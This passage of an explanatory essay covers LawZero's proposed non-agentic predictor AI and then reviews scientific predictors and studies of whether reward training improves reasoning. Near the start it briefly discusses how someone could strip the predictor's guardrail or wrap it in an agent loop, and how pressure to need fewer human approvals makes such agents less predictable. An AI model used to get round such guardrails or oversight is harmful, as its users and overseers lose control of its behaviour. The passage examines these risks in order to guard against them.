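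Bengio accepts that technical safety isn't enough. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He therefore also wants countries to agree on rules for developing and controlling advanced AI.

Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask the predictor only factual questions, and none about how agents behave. This would stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do next to make an illegal drug. Another copy of the predictor would serve as the guardrail.

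These restrictions might not stop people from building an agent for an ordinary purpose. The program in the website example sends queries about whether an action will have a certain result, and a doctor asks the same kind of question about a treatment. The number of questions might be a better clue, since a doctor compares a handful of treatments and a search program may compare a million. A limit on the number of questions would not help if somebody stole the network and ran it on their own computers.

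LawZero mainly wants to prevent accidents in which an AI pursues a goal that nobody gave it. It doesn't claim that its predictor would be safe no matter who used it. The ease of building an outer loop is a weaker objection to the aim of preventing accidents, because whoever writes the loop at least knows what goal it contains.

This advantage will shrink if the outer layer grows. The economic pressure that Branwen described gives owners a reason to add a trained policy, let the program consider more candidates and require fewer human approvals. These changes could make the agent more useful but would make its behavior harder to predict from the code.

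## What predictors trained on scientific data have achieved, and whether they explain

An agent that uses a predictor to forecast the effects of each possible action can only be as good as that predictor. LawZero hasn't reported training such a predictor yet, but scientists have relied on narrower ones for several years, and these show what a system can achieve by fitting data that other people collected. Some are trained on a measure of error or another proper score instead of the log score, but none is rewarded for the effects of its predictions.

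### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on shapes that laboratories had already determined and on a much larger collection of amino acid sequences. For a new protein, the program first searches databases for related sequences in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network uses many such patterns to predict the protein's three-dimensional structure.

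Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released, so nobody can fit a model to the answers. AlphaFold's second version dominated the contest in 2020. According to Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, CASP co-founder John Moult said AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. The program has since predicted more than 200 million structures, which biologists have used in work on a malaria vaccine and on hardier crops. Over 3 million researchers have used the database of these predictions, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug discovery company that Google DeepMind launched.

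AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how a protein binds to other molecules, including possible drugs. On a standard test, it placed about 81% of small molecules within 2 ångströms (slightly more than the length of a typical chemical bond) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier system. A traditional physics-based program reached only about 60% even when given the location of the binding pocket, and AlphaFold 3 reached over 93% with the same information. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports these figures.

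Other groups have taken the work further. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places at the 2026 protein structure prediction contest in Rome, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the most promising structure. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes how the developers of another program, ESMFold2, used it to build an open protein atlas that goes far beyond AlphaFold's. Isomorphic Labs reported that its own system, IsoDDE, more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the binding problems least like the training data, but the company is keeping the system proprietary, according to Scientific American.

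### Weather forecasts

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses equations to calculate how it will change. An AI model learns these changes from past examples. Most such models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The model predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input, repeating this until it reaches the day of interest.

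The ECMWF now runs AI and physics-based forecasts side by side. Its AI system, AIFS, went into operation on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts, followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). If 17 of the 51 show rain in Paris, the chance of rain is about a third. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the AI ensemble scored better than the physics-based one for temperature near the ground at all lead times, but worse for temperature at a pressure level about 16 kilometers up. Across the ECMWF's full set of comparisons, the improvements reached 25%. New versions of AIFS went into operation in May 2026 and also beat the physics-based model on waves and snow cover. In December, Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) described experimental forecasts for up to six weeks ahead.

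These models still depend heavily on physics-based modeling. The ECMWF makes ERA5 by combining observations with a physics-based model, and AIFS also gets its starting conditions from the physics-based system. That dependence may not last, since ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that forecasts directly from satellite and station measurements. The center began to bring this system into real-time use in November.

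Tropical cyclones are a harder test because they are rare and people have to decide whether to evacuate. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared FGN, a model trained on ERA5 and then on more recent operational data, with the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It used the log score to measure how much probability each forecast gave to the area around a storm's true position. FGN did better on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. Its average loss was 0.93 lower, which means it typically gave that area about 2.5 times as much probability.

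However, FGN underestimated the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. Predictors learn the errors in their training data, and ERA5 understates cyclone winds. Later training on better data did not fully correct this. FGN did learn at least one physical relationship it wasn't specifically trained on. It was scored on wind and pressure separately during training, but once Chalumeau and colleagues had corrected for the weak winds, strong winds and low pressure occurred together in its storms much as they do in the operational data.

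### A genome model

Most human DNA does not code for proteins, but some of it controls when genes switch on. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along it, such as how active each gene is in a given type of cell. It learned from large public collections of measurements of human and mouse cells.

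Researchers estimate what a mutation does by running AlphaGenome on the original and mutated sequences and comparing the predictions. In Google DeepMind's tests on 26 collections of known mutation effects, the model matched or beat the best earlier models on nearly all of them. Geneticists use it to narrow down which of a patient's many mutations might matter. In one test on mutations from leukemia patients, it predicted that the mutations would switch on a nearby gene by creating a new place for a certain protein to attach, a mechanism that laboratory work had already established.

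Changing a letter of DNA is an intervention, so AlphaGenome can be used to answer some questions of the form do(x), although it learned mostly from natural sequences. It helps that biologists already know the direction of causation. DNA affects how active a gene is, whereas a gene's activity rarely changes the DNA. The model's predictions are still weak for control regions more than about 100,000 letters from the gene they affect.

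### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

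Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had never seen, and accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

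The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, although a network that had already learned the law of gravity should need very few examples for this task. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five formulas did not include distance. The same search found Newton's formula every time when applied to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

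The force test may have been somewhat harsh. The formula includes the planet's own mass, which barely affects its orbit, so a record of positions contains almost no information about it. But this doesn't explain why distance was missing, since the network could easily have computed it from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and nearly all the moves the networks then predicted were legal. When they trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong. But the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one, so the network had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

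Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started out treating neighboring bins as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network predicted orbits well, and from its internal activity they could read almost exactly the size and shape of each ellipse, which Kepler had used to describe orbits.

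It became a Newton only when they let it see just the last two positions. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity, but the next position also depends on its acceleration a:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

The planet's acceleration is the Sun's gravitational force on it divided by its mass, so a network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to that force. Liu and colleagues could then read the force almost perfectly from the network's internal activity.

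The researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. They also gave every sun the same mass. If the masses had varied, the network would have needed at least a third position to work out how strongly a particular sun pulls. The most awkward result for predictive training is that the network that saw 100 positions and fitted ellipses made better predictions than the one that computed forces, because a long record averages out the noise. Someone who selected the model with the best score would have chosen the one that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did.

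### A weather model that never saw a strong cyclone

Climate change is likely to bring storms stronger than any on record, so it matters whether a model can predict them from weaker ones. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The researchers trained five versions on weather from 1979 to 2015. One was trained on all the data and another on data without cyclones of Category 3 or above. Others were trained on data that lacked these strong cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then used the models to forecast Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

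All the versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Strong and weak cyclones follow the same physics, so a model that had learned the physics should have done better. The results were more encouraging for the versions whose training data lacked strong storms in just one region. They showed some ability to forecast strong storms there after learning from those elsewhere. In a later paper on Dubai's record rainfall of 2024, Sun and others call this "translocation" and distinguish it from true extrapolation.

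*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensemble forecasts and reports that the AI models predicted record heat better than the physics-based one in every region and at every lead time considered. Several other studies had found physics-based models still better at forecasting record-breaking weather, which the paper attributes to the way those studies compared forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 44 degrees, and the local record is 42. An AI model that minimizes its average squared error will forecast 41, so it appears to miss the record, while an ensemble would show a 50% chance of breaking it.

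This is a good answer to the complaint about records, but it only partly answers Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks the record in one city may be ordinary in another, so the training data often includes something like it. FGN's training data also included strong cyclones. Testing whether the newer models can extrapolate would require retraining them without the strong events, which neither Wessel and colleagues nor Chalumeau and colleagues did.

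### Drugs that stay in ruined pockets

Masters and colleagues asked whether models such as AlphaFold 3 understand why a molecule binds to a protein. Their main example was the binding of ATP, which carries energy in cells, to the human protein CDK2. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the protein's pocket help hold it in place.

The researchers changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, using three sets of changes, and used four models to predict where ATP would go in each case. They also ran detailed physical simulations to estimate how much of the time it would stay bound.

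| Change to the pocket | Time bound in the simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in its usual place |
| Replace all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | Much the same position |
| Replace all 11 with bulky phenylalanine | 0% | ATP in or near the pocket, sometimes overlapping the protein |
| Replace each one with a very different amino acid | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

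The glycine result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the simulation also left ATP bound much of the time. The other two changes filled or disrupted the pocket so thoroughly that nothing should have bound there. A second protein, not in the models' training data, gave similar results for three of the four models. Masters and colleagues then made the same changes in 285 known structures and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. It left the molecule where it was in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly.

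The models showed some sensitivity to physics. When the researchers kept the protein intact and changed the molecule instead, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved a modified sugar out of its pocket and partly displaced a version of ATP with a strong positive charge. Masters and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because most of these models depend heavily on related sequences and structures from a database. Changing 11 amino acids in a long chain hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so the network receives almost the same information as before. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a related problem with the shapes of proteins themselves.

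Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested how much this matters in practice. They had been looking for drugs that block Mac1, a part of the virus that causes COVID-19, and had 489 good structures of molecules bound to it that none of the models had trained on. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, compared with 40% for a standard docking program that scores positions with simplified physics. It did about as well on molecules quite unlike any it had trained on, so it wasn't simply reproducing similar drugs from its training data.

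However, AlphaFold 3 could place a molecule correctly and still get the protein's shape wrong. In 20 of the structures, a loop of the protein had swung open, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. Up to 326 earlier Mac1 structures from the same group were public before the models' training data ended, so the test used new molecules in a familiar pocket. Isomorphic Labs says IsoDDE can predict such shape changes even in unfamiliar proteins, but it doesn't mention a test with ruined pockets in its announcement.

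### How a computer can find a formula

Vafa and colleagues identified their network's strange force laws with symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data. A researcher picks the variables and the operations the formula may use, such as addition, division and cosine. The program generates random formulas, measures how well each fits, and keeps the better ones. It makes new candidates by changing symbols in a formula or swapping parts between two formulas, and it adjusts any constants to improve the fit.

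Suppose we measure a force at distances 1, 2 and 4 and get 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. The search might go through these candidates:

| Formula for the force | Number of symbols | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1 | 0.164 |
| 1/r | 3 | 0.033 |
| exp(1 − r) | 4 | 0.005 |
| 1/(r × r) | 5 | 0 |

A formula with enough symbols can fit anything, including the noise in the measurements, so the program adds a penalty for each symbol, much like LawZero's preference for short theories. With only three measurements and a high penalty, the program might have stopped at exp(1 − r). A measurement at a distance of 10 would rule out that formula, which predicts a force about 80 times too small there.

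Pablo Lemos and others used this method in 2023 to recover the law of gravity from about 30 years of data on the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. They trained a neural network to reproduce the movements, then ran symbolic regression on the forces it had learned. The result was equivalent to Newton's formula, and the network also learned the masses of the planets and moons from the data.

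But the researchers had built two of Newton's laws of motion into the network: force equals mass times acceleration, and any two bodies pull on each other equally. They also assumed that physics is the same in every place and direction. These assumptions made the problem much easier by reducing it to finding one unknown function of mass and distance. Liu and colleagues point out that other programs that have recovered physical laws usually rely on similar built-in assumptions, such as symmetry or a limit on the number of terms. In Lemos's case people also knew what the answer should look like, and it is much harder to tell whether an unfamiliar formula is a new law or a coincidence.

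### When accuracy carries over

Predictors have performed best on new cases made of familiar parts. For example, a model trained on Category 5 storms only from the Pacific could handle one in the Atlantic, because the physics is the same. Predictors tend to fail when a shortcut and the real mechanism give the same answers throughout the training data but different answers in new cases. In nature, a protein that closely resembles other ATP-binding proteins almost always has the charges that hold ATP in place, so a model can score well by recognizing the resemblance without learning about the charges.

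Ordinary tests seldom expose such a shortcut, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to a figure that Chalumeau and colleagues cite, so a model could get every strong cyclone wrong and its global score would hardly change. To find the shortcut, someone has to think of a situation in which it would fail and then create that situation.

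Even a routine update to the physics-based system that provides AIFS with its starting point lowered AIFS's scores, most of all in the Arctic. The update changed only ECMWF's estimate of the weather. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that training on data from the updated system improved the scores, and that AIFS still generally forecast Arctic temperatures better than the physics-based model when the center checked both against observations.

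The causal hierarchy theorem concerns causes that passive data leave undetermined, but the orbit experiment failed for a different reason. Lemos and others found the law of gravity in passive data with some assumptions, so the data contained enough information. But Vafa's network could predict orbits around a single sun with a short, correct rule, "continue the ellipse", so its training did little to favor the law of gravity. If the data had also included tides, falling apples and comets that Jupiter pulls off course, a separate rule for each would have taken much longer to describe than one law of gravity. This favors LawZero's plan to train one system on all of science, because fewer shortcuts work across a broad collection of data.

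### Would an explicit causal model help?

Physics-based programs are explicit causal models, and their record against AI predictors is mixed. They predicted cyclone winds more accurately, and the detailed simulations correctly showed molecules leaving the ruined binding pockets. But they were worse at predicting where cyclones would go, and programs using simplified physics placed far fewer of the Mac1 molecules correctly. A program with the right mechanism can still be less accurate than a predictor that uses a shortcut if the program has to simplify the calculation or start from poor measurements.

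Combining the two approaches seems to work better than using either alone. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that rain forecasts improved substantially when the developers imposed simple physical limits on the model's output. Kim and colleagues suggest combining docking with AI predictions because the two methods' scores seem to provide partly independent information about which drugs will bind.

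In all these cases, people supplied the mechanism. LawZero wants a system to find mechanisms itself, in fields where nobody has written down the equations. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues describes a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions. The neural networks in the orbit and pocket experiments did not separate these two jobs, so their failures are not direct evidence against the proposal.

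The design could help most by lowering a predictor's confidence when conditions change. Suppose the predictor had two theories of why ATP binds to CDK2, one based on the protein's relatives and the other on electric charge. Both would fit the natural protein. For the ruined pocket, the first theory would predict that ATP stays and the second that it leaves, so the averaged answer would be uncertain, and researchers would know to run a simulation or an experiment. AlphaFold 3 does give a confidence score, and it was fairly informative on the Mac1 molecules. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 76% of the time. But Masters and colleagues found that, with ruined pockets, the models could assign high confidence to physically impossible structures.

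This benefit depends on the Explainer, the component that proposes hidden facts, coming up with the theory about charge. Biochemists have written about electric charge at length, so a system trained on text could probably find it. For a mechanism that nobody has described, we can so far only hope that a general search will succeed without the strong hints that the successful programs needed. A first test on the orbit data would take little compute, since Vafa's network had only 109 million parameters, far below the limit of about 10 billion that LawZero sets for its small models. The law that the system should find is also already known.

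## What training on rewards adds and what it costs

AlphaFold and the weather models were trained without rewards, but their tasks don't require working through long arguments. The language models that handle such arguments best write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they learned to do this partly from rewards. If those rewards supply an ability that predictive training can't, a system like LawZero's might contain a great deal of knowledge and still fail at difficult reasoning.

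### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Bengio distinguishes rewards for completing tasks or gaining human approval from rewards for correct answers that a program can check. The dispute over reasoning is mostly about checkable answers, such as the final number in a mathematics problem.

In the usual procedure, the model writes several solutions to one problem, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The procedure then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

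A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes solutions with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a blind spot, because the hardest problems most need new methods.

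### Trying a problem 256 times

To find out what a model can do with repeated attempts, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is right. If each try succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 99.4%. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, its pass@256 is only 2.5%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each problem on a test in 2% of its tries. After reward training, it solves half of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the others. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

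Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reward training. The reward-trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than its reward-trained version.

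Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had answered correctly in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the model's correct answers. They concluded that training on rewards makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones.

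They also tested distillation, in which a model learns to predict a stronger model's worked solutions. This did widen the range of problems the model could solve. The result is encouraging for a system without goals, because distillation is a form of predictive training. However, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned from rewards.

A high pass@256 is useful only if something can pick out the right answer from the 256 samples. A proof checker can do this for proofs, and a scaffold could run the model and the checker in a loop. No such checker exists for explanations of why a war began.

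### How well the finding has held up

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, showed that much of the evidence for base models overtaking reward-trained ones was weaker than it looked. Tests usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can write. When the limit was about 8,000, one starting model reached it in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% after reward training. Of nine published reward-trained models tested at the usual limits, only one clearly fell behind its starting model, and that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

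Yang then gave models up to 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems that were not in the training data of the main model under study. Two reward-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind somewhere between about 10 and 60 tries, but two with 7 billion parameters did not.

Results on individual problems differed widely from the average. One starting model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 tries. After reward training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Hard problems generally became easier, but on 2 to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

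In a controlled comparison, Chen Yang trained several versions of one base model and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with rewards fell behind the base model at around 200 tries and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained to imitate examples stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the gains of 20 released models into three parts: finishing before running out of space, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries. The third part contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the reward-trained models had solved, and 3.5% of these successes held up.

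Smaller studies have found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reward training. The base model solved all of them within 64 tries. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reward-trained models recalled facts more easily, but their advantage shrank as the number of tries approached 256.

### Better reasoning without more training

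If rewards mostly make good solutions more frequent, a different way of sampling from the base model might do the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) took the probability that a base model gives to each complete solution, raised it to the fourth power, and sampled in proportion to the result. This strongly favors solutions that were already probable.

Sharpening the probabilities of complete solutions can favor a different first step than sharpening the probabilities at each step. Suppose one solution begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and two others begin with B and have 30% each. B is the more probable first step, at 60%. Raising the first-step probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% increases B to 84%. Doing the same to the complete solutions instead gives A 61%, because the most probable single solution begins with A.

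Nobody can list all possible solutions, so the method approximates a full list by repeatedly revising its text. Each time, it picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favors the more probable one. These revisions make the model generate almost nine times as many tokens as usual.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model for mathematics, were impressive:

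| Test | Base model | Sharpening each step | Sharpening whole solutions | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

The rewards were only for mathematics problems, so the programming comparison favors the sampling method. That method's slowness may not be a lasting obstacle, since *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

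Karan and Du's sampling method did much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried it on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Reward training raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the sampling brought no consistent gain and made the model more likely to repeat itself or stop without an answer.

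Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, they used the reward-trained model's. These substitutions affected only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the reward-trained model usually did, recovered 35%. The reward-trained model also wrote "Wait" about six times per solution, often before checking its work. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%, so the reward-trained model had apparently learned when a check was worthwhile.

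A system without goal-directed training would have to get these few decisions right another way. Developers could collect many attempts, have a program check the answers, and train a predictor to estimate how likely a half-finished solution is to end correctly. A scaffold could then continue only the promising solutions. LawZero's Explainer and predictor would divide the work similarly, but LawZero has yet to report how this compares with reward training.

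### When rewards teach new methods

In some experiments, training on rewards has clearly done more than make a model's existing solutions more frequent. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for a type of puzzle, so no model could have seen a solution in its training data. Their starting model solved none of the test problems in 128 tries, and it learned nothing from a pass/fail reward because every attempt in every group failed.

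The team then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After this warm-up, they went back to the pass/fail reward. The model solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 more steps, and then its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time. They had defined the rules, so they could check every step. They then gave it problems, most of which were too long to solve step by step in the space allowed. Before reward training, the model solved only 17.5% of them, even with 1,024 tries, and none in the two hardest groups.

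After long reward training, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries. It had learned valid shortcuts that combined several steps into one and reused them on new problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a version to imitate its own successful attempts. This version improved faster at first but then stalled, and took many invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt can contain a bad step, and a model trained only on successes will copy it. Reward training also discourages steps that are common in failures. A predictor could learn from failures too, as long as its data include them.

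Rewards may also be more useful when a model can act. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Within 64 tries, the reward-trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the starting model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had not, and missed one that it had. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than one time in five. On mathematics without a search tool, both solved 84. *KARL* (2026) also reports that, after reward training, search agents solved questions they had never solved before.

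Imitation and rewards can work well together. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary reward training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average. In another version, the model trained first on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability and then on rewards, for three rounds, and its pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. The teacher's solutions probably supplied the new methods, and the reward training probably made the model use them more reliably.

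The two sides of the dispute have mostly studied different situations. On standard mathematics problems, the usual amount of reward training makes small models more reliable but teaches them little new. Long training, partial credit or a few outside examples can teach methods that the starting model practically never finds. Yue and colleagues' claim has held up reasonably well for current methods, but it doesn't apply to reward training in general.

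### Long proofs

The difference between reliability and new ability matters less in a long argument. Suppose a proof has 200 steps at which a model could go wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a correct proof about once in 1.4 billion tries, which is possible in principle but would take too long to be practical. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about once in seven tries.

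The mathematical results of late 2026 involve much harder problems than these experiments. In December, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing a counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted the central theorem.

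Leading models are generally trained with rewards for checkable answers, which very likely helped them learn mathematics, but a finished proof isn't enough to tell how much. Measuring the contribution of rewards would require comparing the model with the same model trained without them. Most published comparisons use models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to a much larger model with far more reward training.

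### A physics model before and after

BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a larger experiment. BenchFlow started from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 320 billion parameters, and trained it with rewards on research tasks written by physicists. Programs graded the results. BenchFlow reports these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.3-Flash | Feynman-0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Complete physics projects (FrontierPhysics) | 1.5% | 7.1% |
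| Research tasks across the sciences (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| General computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 35.8% | 37.9% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89.5% | 89.8% |

The seemingly large gains on research tasks rest on few successes. The 7.1% on FrontierPhysics, which BenchFlow also created, is 4 tasks out of 56. Feynman-0 Flash had three times the nominal time limit on the first two tests. Other testers produced the GLM-5.3-Flash scores on every test except GPQA Diamond, sometimes with different software and settings.

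BenchFlow ran Feynman-0 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on Terminal-Bench-Science and compared the results task by task. Feynman-0 Flash solved six tasks that GLM-5.3-Flash had not, and five of them were outside physics, so it had probably learned something general about doing research on a computer.

On GPQA Diamond, where both models ran under the same conditions, the score hardly changed. This fits the view that training on rewards improves how a model uses its knowledge more than it adds new knowledge, although a model that already scores 89.5% has little room to improve. GLM-5.3-Flash was already a finished assistant, so these figures can't show what predictive training alone would have achieved.

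### The range of ideas

A model that returns to the same few solutions could be a poor source of scientific ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the central puzzles of recent papers and asked them for hypotheses. The scientists who wrote those papers then rated the hypotheses. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

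The researchers measured diversity separately, by converting each hypothesis into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Hypotheses from chat models without a reasoning stage clustered together, while those from reasoning models were more spread out and did not differ significantly in diversity from the human authors' hypotheses.

This doesn't show that rewards increase variety, because chat models have usually had reward training too and the two groups differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues compared a base model with its reward-trained version more directly, though on mathematics. Among 16 solutions to the same problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, while the reward-trained version wrote 3.2. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) also found that ideas from AI research agents were 7.5% less varied than human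 papers in the same areas. Extra reasoning may make a model's ideas more varied even if rewards for a single right answer reduce that variety.

The models in the study by Bao and colleagues hardly ever proposed that an expected effect does not exist. Human authors proposed this in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. This weakness may not come from training on human approval, because base models, which lack that training, weren't consistently better. It may come instead from the scientific literature, which contains few negative results, so a system with purely predictive training could easily learn it too.

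### What a model loses

A model that earns rewards for its answers no longer needs to predict what other people would write. Li and others (2024) found that chatbots trained on human approval had become worse than their base models at predicting the next word in ordinary documents. Li and others suggested that these chatbots plan their answers around phrases they use repeatedly, which helps them write coherently but makes them worse at predicting other text.

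The later findings on repeated openings support the same conclusion. A model that is almost certain to begin with "Alright" will get a poor log score whenever a human solution begins differently.

Rewarding right answers can also damage a model's calibration. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will be right 52% of the time, while one that always answers A will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A toward 100%, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Under the log score, the model would get the best expected score by staying at 60%.

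This may partly explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were more overconfident than their base models. Asking a model the same question many times won't necessarily reveal this overconfidence. When Chen Yang's models settled on one wrong answer to a hard problem, their attempts agreed, so confidence measured by agreement would be high.

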